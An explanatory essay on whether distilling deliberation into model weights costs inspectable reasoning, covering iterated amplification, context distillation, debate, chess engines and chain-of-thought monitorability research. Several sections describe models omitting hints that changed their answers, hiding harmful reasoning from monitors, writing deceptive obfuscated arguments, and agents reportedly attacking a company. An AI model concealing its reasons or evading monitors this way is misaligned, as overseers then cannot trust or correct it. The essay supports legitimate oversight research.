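# Does compiling deliberation into a model's weights trade away inspectable reasoning?

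## What does it mean to compile deliberation into weights?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the program runs a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each pass also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which a person can't interpret just by looking at them.

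A model can use its own output as scratch paper because each token it writes becomes input to later passes. The steps it writes before an answer are its chain of thought (CoT). A system can also reach an answer slowly by splitting the question among many helpers, or by searching through possible moves, as game-playing programs do. These processes take time and money, and they leave intermediate steps that people can inspect.

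Compiling a slow process means training a model to give the same answers without the visible steps. The usual method is distillation, which adjusts the weights of a student model until its outputs resemble a teacher's. The teacher may be a larger model, a team, or the same model with more time to think. The word "compile" comes from programming, where a compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions that run fast but that few people can follow. The analogy is imperfect because a correct compiler guarantees that the program does what the source code specifies, whereas distillation only pushes the student towards the teacher's outputs on the questions in the training data.

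### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification, a proposal from AI safety research, requires this step. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train models on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. One such task is comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where an expert's judgment may be far from the best one and the real results arrive ten years later. In their method, a person, H, consults several copies of A, the model being trained. H and the copies form a composite system, Amplify(H, A), and training runs as follows.

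1. The program draws a question q. H poses a subquestion q₁, and a copy of the model returns an answer a₁. After k such exchanges H writes an answer a to the whole question.
2. The program stores the transcript (q, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ, aₖ, a).
3. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate H's choices of subquestion and final answer. H′ can then stand in for H, so that H's time no longer limits the supply of examples.
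4. H′ and the copies answer many more questions, and A trains on the resulting pairs (q, a). The exchanges in between are not part of those pairs.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an early critique of the scheme, writes the loop as A(n+1) = Distil(Amplify(H, A(n))), where A(n) is the model after n rounds. A(0) answers at random, so H ignores it, and A(1) learns to copy the answers H can give alone. In the next round, H can hand simple parts of a question to copies of A(1) and give slightly better answers, which A(2) then learns. The 2018 implementation ran the four steps at the same time instead of in separate rounds, but the logic is the same.

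OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) likens the loop to the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess and the network then learns to predict the search's result. Unlike Go, whose rules decide who won, amplification has no outside score, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies.

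Distillation limits the work needed to answer a question. Without it, every helper would have to be another person with helpers of their own. If each question splits into three, ten levels of splitting take 88,573 separate answers and eleven take 265,720, so each further round roughly triples the work. With distillation, H makes three calls to the current model in round eleven, as in round two. In the 2018 set-up, one amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls each to the model and to H′.

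The ideal limit of the loop is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would with access to the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. If distillation were perfect, A(1) would match one person working alone, A(2) a person who can consult such people, and A(n) a tree of people n levels deep.

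A reader of that post asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries. paulfchristiano guessed something like going from no calculus to general relativity, provided that the helpers can pass each other pointers, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree would need about 1.1 billion people working for a day each, or about three million years of labour for one question, so HCH can only serve as a standard to approximate.

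HCH is also an incomplete standard. If each Hugh merely passes his question on, it never gets answered, so the subquestions have to get smaller. Where they do not, more than one machine fits the definition, and paulfchristiano concedes that ruling out a bad one takes separate work. More important for inspection, HCH specifies answers but not how a trained model computes them, so the network need not contain the tree of subquestions used in the definition. Christiano and colleagues say the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and they expect the learned procedure to differ from it in general. They count that as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than solving its pieces separately.

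### One question, before and after

The transit example begins with three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Suppose the copies reply that the first design serves more people, that the second is cheaper, and that the first depends on a risky tunnel. H weighs the replies and chooses the second design. The transcript has eight entries: the question, three subquestions, three replies and the verdict. A reader can spot a wrong cost estimate, or notice that nobody asked about disruption during construction. But the reader can see how H weighed ridership against risk only to the extent that H wrote it into the verdict.

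The resulting training example contains only the question and the answer, "the second design". After distillation, the new model answers a similar question by naming a design. It may need several forward passes to generate the answer, but it doesn't write out any reasoning.

Even the transcript showed only one level of reasoning, not a full tree, because each round performs a single step of decomposition and the copies that answer the subquestions are themselves compiled models from earlier in training. The reply that the second design is cheaper therefore came without any reasoning shown. To examine it, an overseer has to put that subquestion to the amplified system and read a new transcript, then do the same one level further down. But the new transcript shows how the system would split the subquestion now, so it can't establish how the copy arrived at its reply. One commenter on *Problems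 with Amplification/Distillation* liked HCH because people could inspect its small tasks and trace how problems arise, but granted that distillation makes this messier.

Developers can sample transcripts during training, correct bad decompositions and throw out bad examples. But a city official who later asks the compiled model about a new pair of designs has no transcript for that case. The official could run the slow process on the same question to see whether the two answers agree, but this would use the computation that compilation was meant to save. Agreement would give the fast answer some support without showing how the compiled model reached it.

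### What the training objective compares

The mathematics is easiest to see where the slow element is only a long prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Let C be the prompt, X a text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model under training, with weights θ. Training minimises

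L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ) = Σ_X p₀(X | C) · log [ p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the student gives little probability to text that is likely under the teacher. The student learns to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. Ordinary training on the prompt's text has a different effect. A model with the list 1, 2, …, 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list as data does not predict 64 straight away, though it picks up the counting quickly once a list begins. A context-distilled model would predict 64 from the start, without the list in its prompt.

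Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to reasoning. Their teacher receives full instructions and produces an output y, containing working and a final answer. A function f selects the part of y that the student must reproduce, and training raises the average of log P_student( f(y) | x ), where x is a shorter prompt without the instructions. If f removes the working, as it did in their experiments on eight-digit addition, the student learns to give the answer without writing any reasoning that a reader could inspect. The student learns to write out the working as well if f leaves y unchanged.

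A later variant, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), reverses the divergence. The student writes responses without the context, and training minimises D_KL(student ‖ teacher) on them. The student then concentrates on the responses most probable under the teacher and drops the rarer ones. In all these versions, the loss depends only on output probabilities, so two students with the same outputs get the same loss even if their internal procedures are entirely different.

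*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) separates work that distils a fixed context, such as a constitution or a persona, from work that distils a teacher's reasoning. The difference matters a good deal for inspection, because a developer who distils a fixed context still has the original text, while a student model that skips the reasoning a teacher would write out for each question leaves no record of it.

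### Four things that training can target

The answer alone is only one possible target. In the transit example, the choices look like this:

| Training target | What the model produces | What a person can read in use |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | "The second design" | The verdict |
| The written trace | Subquestions, replies, then the verdict | The trace and the verdict |
| A sequence of internal states | Several steps of activations, then the verdict | The verdict |
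| An external program | Code that compares costs and benefits, which a computer then runs | The code, its inputs and its result |

Training on the written trace moves the skill of deliberating into the student's weights, but the student still writes its deliberation out. This saves money if the student is smaller than the teacher or the trace is shorter. A program is easier to check in one way, because anyone can rerun it and test it line by line, but the model chose that program in forward passes that may have left no explanation. Training on internal states produces latent reasoning, in which the model still works in steps, but the steps are numbers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point to research models that reason this way without any text, but note that no developer has confirmed using such an architecture in a frontier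 model. Readable reasoning therefore disappears under two of the four training targets, the answer alone and the internal states.

### Readable, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning text that remains can still mislead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (how well an unaided person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the final output). A trace in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Neither score measures whether the trace is consistent with the answer.

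Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the available information. The paper defines a behaviour as monitorable for a class of monitors if a monitor in that class detects the property more accurately than a baseline does on new cases. An expert can therefore detect a property from a trace that is useless to a weaker judge.

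Their experiments give some reason to distinguish the two. In one, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest causal evidence that the stated step affected the answer. But when a jury of language models graded the analyses using the code, the trace and the correct answer, its accuracy was only 0.42. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have scored 0.53. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury itself seems responsible for much of the failure. In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, while seven analyses of the network failed to isolate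 a compact mechanism. A rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the trace gave the monitor no measurable advantage.

An observer's conclusions also depend on what they can access. Li and colleagues distinguish the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a developer's summary, and the explanation that a user sees. An answer-only model has no raw trace to summarise. It can still write a fluent explanation afterwards if asked, but the existence of that explanation is no evidence that it describes the internal computation.

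Davies and Bearman set out a sequence of requirements for monitoring. The reasoning must exist as text and be necessary for hard tasks; people must be able to read it; it must be faithful; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it; and it must reveal more than the model's actions alone. Compiling to the answer fails the first requirement because the model no longer writes out its reasoning. A model can also fail it by still writing a chain of thought but depending on it less. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models, and that it could complete far more tasks without writing one.

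## How much of the slow process can people inspect?

Compiling deliberation into a model's weights can make reasoning less inspectable only if people could inspect the slow process to begin with. A person can check any single question in a tree of subquestions, but hardly anyone could check them all.

Suppose each question splits into five subquestions, and the splitting continues for six levels below the original question. The tree then contains

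1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = (5⁷ − 1) / 4 = 19,531 questions.

Reading the reasoning behind this one answer takes about 651 hours, or sixteen working weeks, at two minutes per question. Four fifths of the questions (15,625) are on the bottom level, furthest from the verdict.

A reader can also check only part of the tree. A single path from the verdict to the bottom passes through seven questions and takes 14 minutes to check. If the reader knows which of the five replies to doubt at each level, the path leads to the source of the error. Otherwise, the reader can check questions at random. If 1% of the questions have bad answers, 300 random checks, which take ten hours, have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the verdict depends on a single bad answer, the same checks have only about a 1.5% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore show that a tree is mostly sound, which is good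 enough only when a few errors can't change the verdict.

The two minutes are also an assumption, and the right figure depends on how much each helper sees. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a commentary on Christiano's proposal, distinguishes two versions. With "high bandwidth" oversight, each person gets between 15 minutes and a day and may look at as much of the material as time allows. If checking each question also takes 15 minutes, the tree above takes about 4,900 hours. With "low bandwidth" oversight, each person sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which corresponds to a range of roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. The limit is there for security, because a misleading argument or a threat could corrupt one helper and spread to others through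 the replies. People can rule out such messages in advance only if the set of possible messages is small.

Smaller pieces are easier to check, but a reader also learns less from each. Christiano gives the example of someone who claims that a picture shows a cat because the ears are pointed, supports this with the claim that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and continues down to single pixels. Anyone can check a pixel, but a person who sees the whole picture recognises the cat at once, using knowledge that they can't fully put into steps. Low-bandwidth helpers have to do without that knowledge, and the commentary concludes that a system of such helpers would not reason like a human. So every step in a tree could be readable while the tree as a whole is still very hard to understand.

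### One layer of reasoning above compiled helpers

All of this assumes that somebody produced the 19,531 questions and answers. In iterated amplification nobody does, because from the second round on, H's helpers are compiled models. A(6) stands in for a tree with five levels below its top question. When H consults copies of A(6), H writes five subquestions, receives five replies and gives a verdict. If distillation worked perfectly, this verdict would match that of the full tree of 19,531 questions. The transcript contains only six of those questions, because nobody asked the other 19,525.

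Beth Barnes, who had worked on related proposals at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that running the real tree with people is hard even on a small scale. Helpers at different places in the tree must not know each other's context, so a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people.

To unroll the missing layers, an overseer gives each of the five subquestions to H, who works with copies of A(5), then gives each of the resulting 25 to H with copies of A(4), and so on until H answers the bottom questions alone. This takes 3,906 transcripts with decompositions, plus 15,625 direct answers. H′, the model that imitates H, could do most of this work, but the overseer would then be reading H′'s decompositions instead of a person's. The developers must also have saved a copy of the model from every round. The 2018 implementation had no separate rounds to save, and its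 helpers used a running average of the model's weights over about 1,000 batches of training data.

An overseer who doubts a particular reply can unroll only that branch, which takes six transcripts instead of 3,906. But the overseer again has to know which reply to doubt.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five symbolic puzzles. The last column of the table shows how many times they called on H during training.

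| Task | A typical question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | If a fixed rearrangement of 64 items runs k times, where does item x end up? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | Given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z), what is the value of x? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Given 64 points in several separate trees, what is the label of the tree containing x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | In a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, how far is it from s to t? | 24,000 |
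| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | 10,000 |

No person took part as H. For each task H was a program with a fixed rule for splitting questions, and H′ learned to imitate that program. In permutation powering, the rule halves the number of repetitions. If σ is the rearrangement,

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find σ⁶³(x), H asks a copy of the model for σ³¹(x) and receives y. It then asks for σ³¹(y), receives z, and looks up σ(z). The full calculation, broken down to single lookups, has 94 questions, 63 of which are lookups. A training transcript contains only the top step.

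The models learned these tasks with modestly more training steps than models trained on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed only the thousands of decompositions in the table, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. The model always scored below the amplified system it was copying, and that system did slightly worse again on questions one level deeper, because it needed several correct replies at once.

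The experiments contained almost no deliberation that people would want to inspect. The puzzles used strings of two to eight symbols, with a pair of letters standing for each item. Anyone who knew the rule could check a transcript, but a program could do it faster, and the puzzles involved no value judgments or ambiguous words. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and OpenAI described the settings as "simple toy algorithmic domains" in its announcement. The experiments support the claim that the loop can train a model. They measured accuracy and the computation required, but did not test whether somebody reading the transcripts would catch a bad decomposition.

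### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Evidence about reasoning in ordinary language comes from debate, a related proposal in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a human judge picks the better one. Barnes told Filan that a debate follows one path down a tree of arguments. The hope was that a judge could trust the whole tree after seeing one path, because the opposing debater would steer towards any flaw in it. Readers of large trees don't know where to look for flaws, and such an opponent would show them. Barnes and her colleagues tested debate with people who knew physics, who argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little. The judges were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

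The hope ran into a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a wrong answer in which every step looks plausible, and neither side can tell which step is false. The honest debater may know independently that the conclusion is wrong, but can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere.

For example, a quick test proves that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a suitable number X, and argues that it has none below X and none above X. At least one of those two statements is false, but the opponent can't reliably say which without knowing how to find the factors.

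There is a general recipe. Let F be a false claim, and let A be some statement that both debaters think is about as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater asserts A, and also asserts that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the implication if A is true, and A itself if it isn't. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts

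B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

Both hold if A is true, and exactly one fails if A is false. The debater can split the implication "A implies F" in the same way, then split the new assertions again. After d rounds the argument has 2ᵈ assertions, and exactly one is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, so a judge who checks 50 has about a 5% chance of including the false one.

Honest arguments can look the same to the judge, with a long list of sound steps and an opponent who insists that one of them must be wrong. In the RSA case, a judge might learn to distrust this style of argument because finding factors is much harder than testing for them. Barnes's group found no comparable warning sign in their physics examples. Making both sides write out their whole argument in advance helps only when the argument is short enough to write out and check.

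In amplification, the same failure occurs when H splits a question into subquestions that the copies can't answer. The copies reply anyway, each reply looks reasonable, H combines them correctly, and the verdict is wrong. Telling this tree from a sound one may require unpacking all of it, which would take the same 651 hours. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the evidence comes from people playing the part of models, and trained models might be better or worse at building such arguments. Theorists have since designed a debate protocol that lets them prove useful results about the problem, but those results don't settle whether the problem arises in practice when questions are split up.

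Barnes also pointed to knowledge that doesn't come as steps, so splitting a question more finely won't make it readable. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. A judge would need to go through that data again to check the rule. An expert can likewise be justifiably confident without having an argument that a layperson could follow and verify.

### Does a written chain of thought give the real reasons?

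A chain of thought from a single model avoids the problem of compiled helpers. A person with access to the trace can read all of it, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually give a model a multiple-choice question once without help and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint might be a supposed expert's opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer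 than faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign that the reasoning is faithful. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. When this training increased the use of hints as a shortcut to reward, the chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which the model's text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged "consistency" hints least often, at 35.5%, followed by hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, at 53.9%. Training type and model family predicted faithfulness better than size did.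 So the low figures for the two earlier models are not typical of all reasoning models, though even the best-scoring model failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgment when they write the answer. The gap could also arise because answers are shorter and leave most things out. In either case, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgments.

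These percentages are imprecise because they depend on how cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the hints that appeal to an opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers have tried to make traces more faithful, for example by training models so that the answer depends more on the written steps. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such methods optimise particular proxies for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

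The test is also flawed because a model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. The evaluation organisation METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints, these 16 changes could have been counted as unfaithful even if the hints had not caused them. Anthropic's later work corrects for guesses spread evenly over the options, but METR points out that a model may rule out one or two options before guessing. Young's runs always used the most probable next token, which should make such accidental changes rarer.

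### What an incomplete trace can still expose

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace can leave out causes and still give a monitor enough to catch misbehaviour. They give two reasons why monitoring may work. First, some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results, so part of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even though they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit much less dependable, since further training could remove it.

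METR tested when a model needs its written reasoning and when it merely uses it. Its researchers collected 199 math problems with whole-number answers, which make lucky guesses unlikely, and kept those that a given model failed in all ten attempts. They then supplied clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. For each clue, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to work it out without writing anything. They counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if that probability was 1% or less. The three clues they took from Anthropic's original test were trivial for every model they tried.

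METR's result depends on how it defined an unfaithful trace. For example, if a clue reads "7 + 8 \* 2", a trace might attribute the numbers to a dream, multiply 8 by 2, add 7 and answer 23. Under a strict definition this is unfaithful, because the trace misstates where the numbers came from. Under METR's relaxed definition it is faithful, because the trace shows every major step of the calculation. METR found at most three unfaithful traces by the relaxed definition among 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning, but by the strict definition the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

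METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read each problem, trace and answer, without the original prompt, and judge whether the model had really solved the problem or had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate stayed at about 99% even for clues so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to use them, where the traces often didn't mention the clue. The low faithfulness scores of Chen and colleagues and METR's high detection rates can therefore both be right, because a trace that doesn't mention the clue may still not look like a genuine solution.

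The detection rates probably overstate how well the method works. METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them. Using a clue is also rather different from sabotage or deception. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 380 others. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to discard a suspicious output and generate another.

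Reading the trace is only useful if it reveals more than the model's actions do. Korbak and colleagues expect that it will, because misbehaving models have often stated their plans in the text, in phrases such as "Let's sabotage". Direct comparisons are harder to find, but *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes one for models that run the same layers several times before producing each token. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, and on some tasks the actions became even less informative as the number of loops grew. In several examples from one small model, the final answer got shorter and no longer included an explanation of how a planted cue had affected it, while the chain of thought still did. The "action" here is only the text of an answer, which may be a poor guide to agents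 that run commands and edit files. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor, so reading the trace does not always give an advantage.

Most of the evidence about agents in real use comes from developers. Davies and Bearman report that after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, which a company is making about its own tool. Developers have reasons to keep raw traces private, because competitors could train models on them and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman point out that a third party cannot reproduce a developer's published scores without the traces.

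A harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence than one that reveals a plan. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations and write down only the rest, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. METR's best results apply to clues that the models it tested, all from 2025, could not work out without writing. As models solve more without writing, which OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, fewer tasks will require them to write out the relevant reasoning.

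## How is slow reasoning compiled, and what does it save?

Besides determining what people can still read, the choice of training target affects how accurate and how cheap the compiled model is.

### Chess without search

Chess gives an unusually clear measure of what compilation loses, because researchers can compare how well the same network plays with and without slow search. A chess program searches by trying out sequences of moves and replies, then scoring the positions they lead to. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, guides its search with a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. Either network can also choose moves on its own.

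In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. Its ratings use the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

| Program | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
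| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Compiled Stockfish (270 million weights) | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

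Without search, AlphaZero's rating falls by 478 Elo points if its value network chooses the moves and by 693 if its policy network does. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero, the drops are 440 and 566. Both programs' networks learned from games played with search, but this training did not fully replace search during play.

The compiled Stockfish in the table is the researchers' own model. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, extracted about 530 million positions, and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 24 years if Stockfish made them one after another. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network to predict the right bin for a position s and a move a. If z_k is the win percentage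 that bin k represents, the compiled player chooses

â(s) = arg max_a Σ_k z_k · P_θ(z_k | s, a),

which is the legal move with the highest expected win percentage. It does not look at any replies. Memory can't explain its results, since only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzles had appeared in training.

The compiled player's rating is 412 points below that of the Stockfish version it imitates, so it can expect about one point from twelve games against it. It also failed about 23 times as many puzzles, though the puzzle scores look closer. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs it reached only 2299. To explain the difference, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions where programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its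 occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They claim grandmaster level only against human opponents. Increasing the network from 9 million weights to 136 million added 234 points to its tournament rating, while doubling it from there added only 40.

The training target also mattered. A small network trained to predict the win percentage for every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for one trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. Much of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, because an average position provides about 29 scores but only one best move.

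The compiled player also had trouble finishing games. In an overwhelming position, several moves fall into the top bin, and the model has no record of why it chose its last move. It can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one that needed five, and it might not have continued that line on the next turn. The researchers fixed this by checking such positions with Stockfish and playing Stockfish's top choice, so the player without search sometimes relied on search to win. A search program can also show the sequence of moves it expects, whereas the compiled player gives only a percentage for each move.

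Compilation did not save time here either. The player runs a forward pass for each legal move, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as impractically slow. Stockfish's network is small and specialised, so searching with it is quick.

### Training on the answer and discarding the working

Leaving out the slow process usually saves more with language models, because every written token requires another forward pass. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. They call any method that generates intermediate text "System 2" and direct answering "System 1", after the psychologists' terms for deliberate and automatic thinking. The model dates from 2023, so the figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for judging what current models can do.

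If x is a question, z the intermediate text and y the answer, the procedure is as follows.

1. The slow method runs several times on each question x, and each run produces a pair (z, y).
2. The researchers discard z and keep the majority answer. If no answer has a majority, they drop the question. For tasks that compare two items, they swap the order instead, and keep the question only if the same item wins both times.
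3. They train the model on the remaining pairs (x, y).

The filter checks only whether the slow method is consistent, so nobody has to know the correct answers. The table below shows accuracy for each task, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. In the fourth row, accuracy means agreement with human judges.

| Task | Slow method | Direct answer | Slow process | Compiled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
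| Join the last letters of given words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Track a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Trivia with a biasing opinion in the prompt | Remove the opinion, then answer | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Choose the better of two responses | Score both on several criteria, then average | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
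| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Write a chain of thought | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

In three of the five tasks, the compiled model beat the process it imitated. The filter explains part of this, because the student learned only from the teacher's more dependable answers. In the last-letter task, accuracy was 98.0% with the filter and 87.5% without it. But training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the slow method. The training took only three steps on 200 examples, which suggests that the model could nearly do the task beforehand.

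The coin task is better evidence that a model can absorb a slow method. A model trained on filtered direct answers scored 54.5%, slightly worse than the untrained model, while one trained on the slow method's answers scored 75.7%. But adding a hint such as "Flip means reverse" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 66.8%, so the slow method may have helped largely by making the question clearer. A model can learn to do this without writing the clearer version down.

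The questions in the trivia task came with somebody's opinion, which tends to pull models towards a wrong answer. The slow method rewrites the prompt without the opinion, then answers the new prompt. A reader can compare the two prompts to check that the rewrite removed nothing important. The compiled model resists the opinion without producing a rewrite to compare. On questions with no biasing opinion, the slow method did worse than direct answering (69.3% against 73.8%), and the compiled model did better than both (78.6%). But there were only 50 such questions, so the compiled model's lead over direct answering is only two or three questions.

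The largest saving came in the fourth task, where the model judges other models' responses. The slow process lists criteria for a good response, scores both responses on each criterion, and averages the scores. The compiled judge gives its verdict in four tokens. It is also less affected by the order of the responses. Swapping them changed its verdict in 12.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the slow process and 56.7% for the untrained model. The filter selected for this consistency. On MT-bench, a different set of conversations from the one it trained on, the compiled judge agreed with people 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow process.

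One training example shows how losing the scores can hide an error. A user complains that their coffee tastes watery. Response A gives general advice about the amount of coffee and the grind, while response B asks how the user made the coffee. The slow process gave A four out of five for personalisation, on the grounds that A had considered the user's brewing method, and gave B one. But the user hadn't mentioned a brewing method, and only B asked about it. Anyone who reads the scores can spot the error and discount the verdict, but the compiled judge would return only its preference for A.

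The researchers also trained a judge that wrote out its scores and explanations before giving a verdict. On MT-bench, the version that gave only the verdict agreed with people more often in seven of eight categories. For mathematics questions, its agreement rate was 77.0%, compared with 67.8% for the version that explained first. A developer who cared only about agreement with people would therefore have no reason to keep the explanations.

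Token counts can exaggerate the saving. The slow judge generates about 530 times as many tokens as the compiled one, but Yu and colleagues put its cost at only five to six times that of an ordinary evaluation. The cost ratio is probably lower because even a judge that gives a short verdict has to process the question and both responses.

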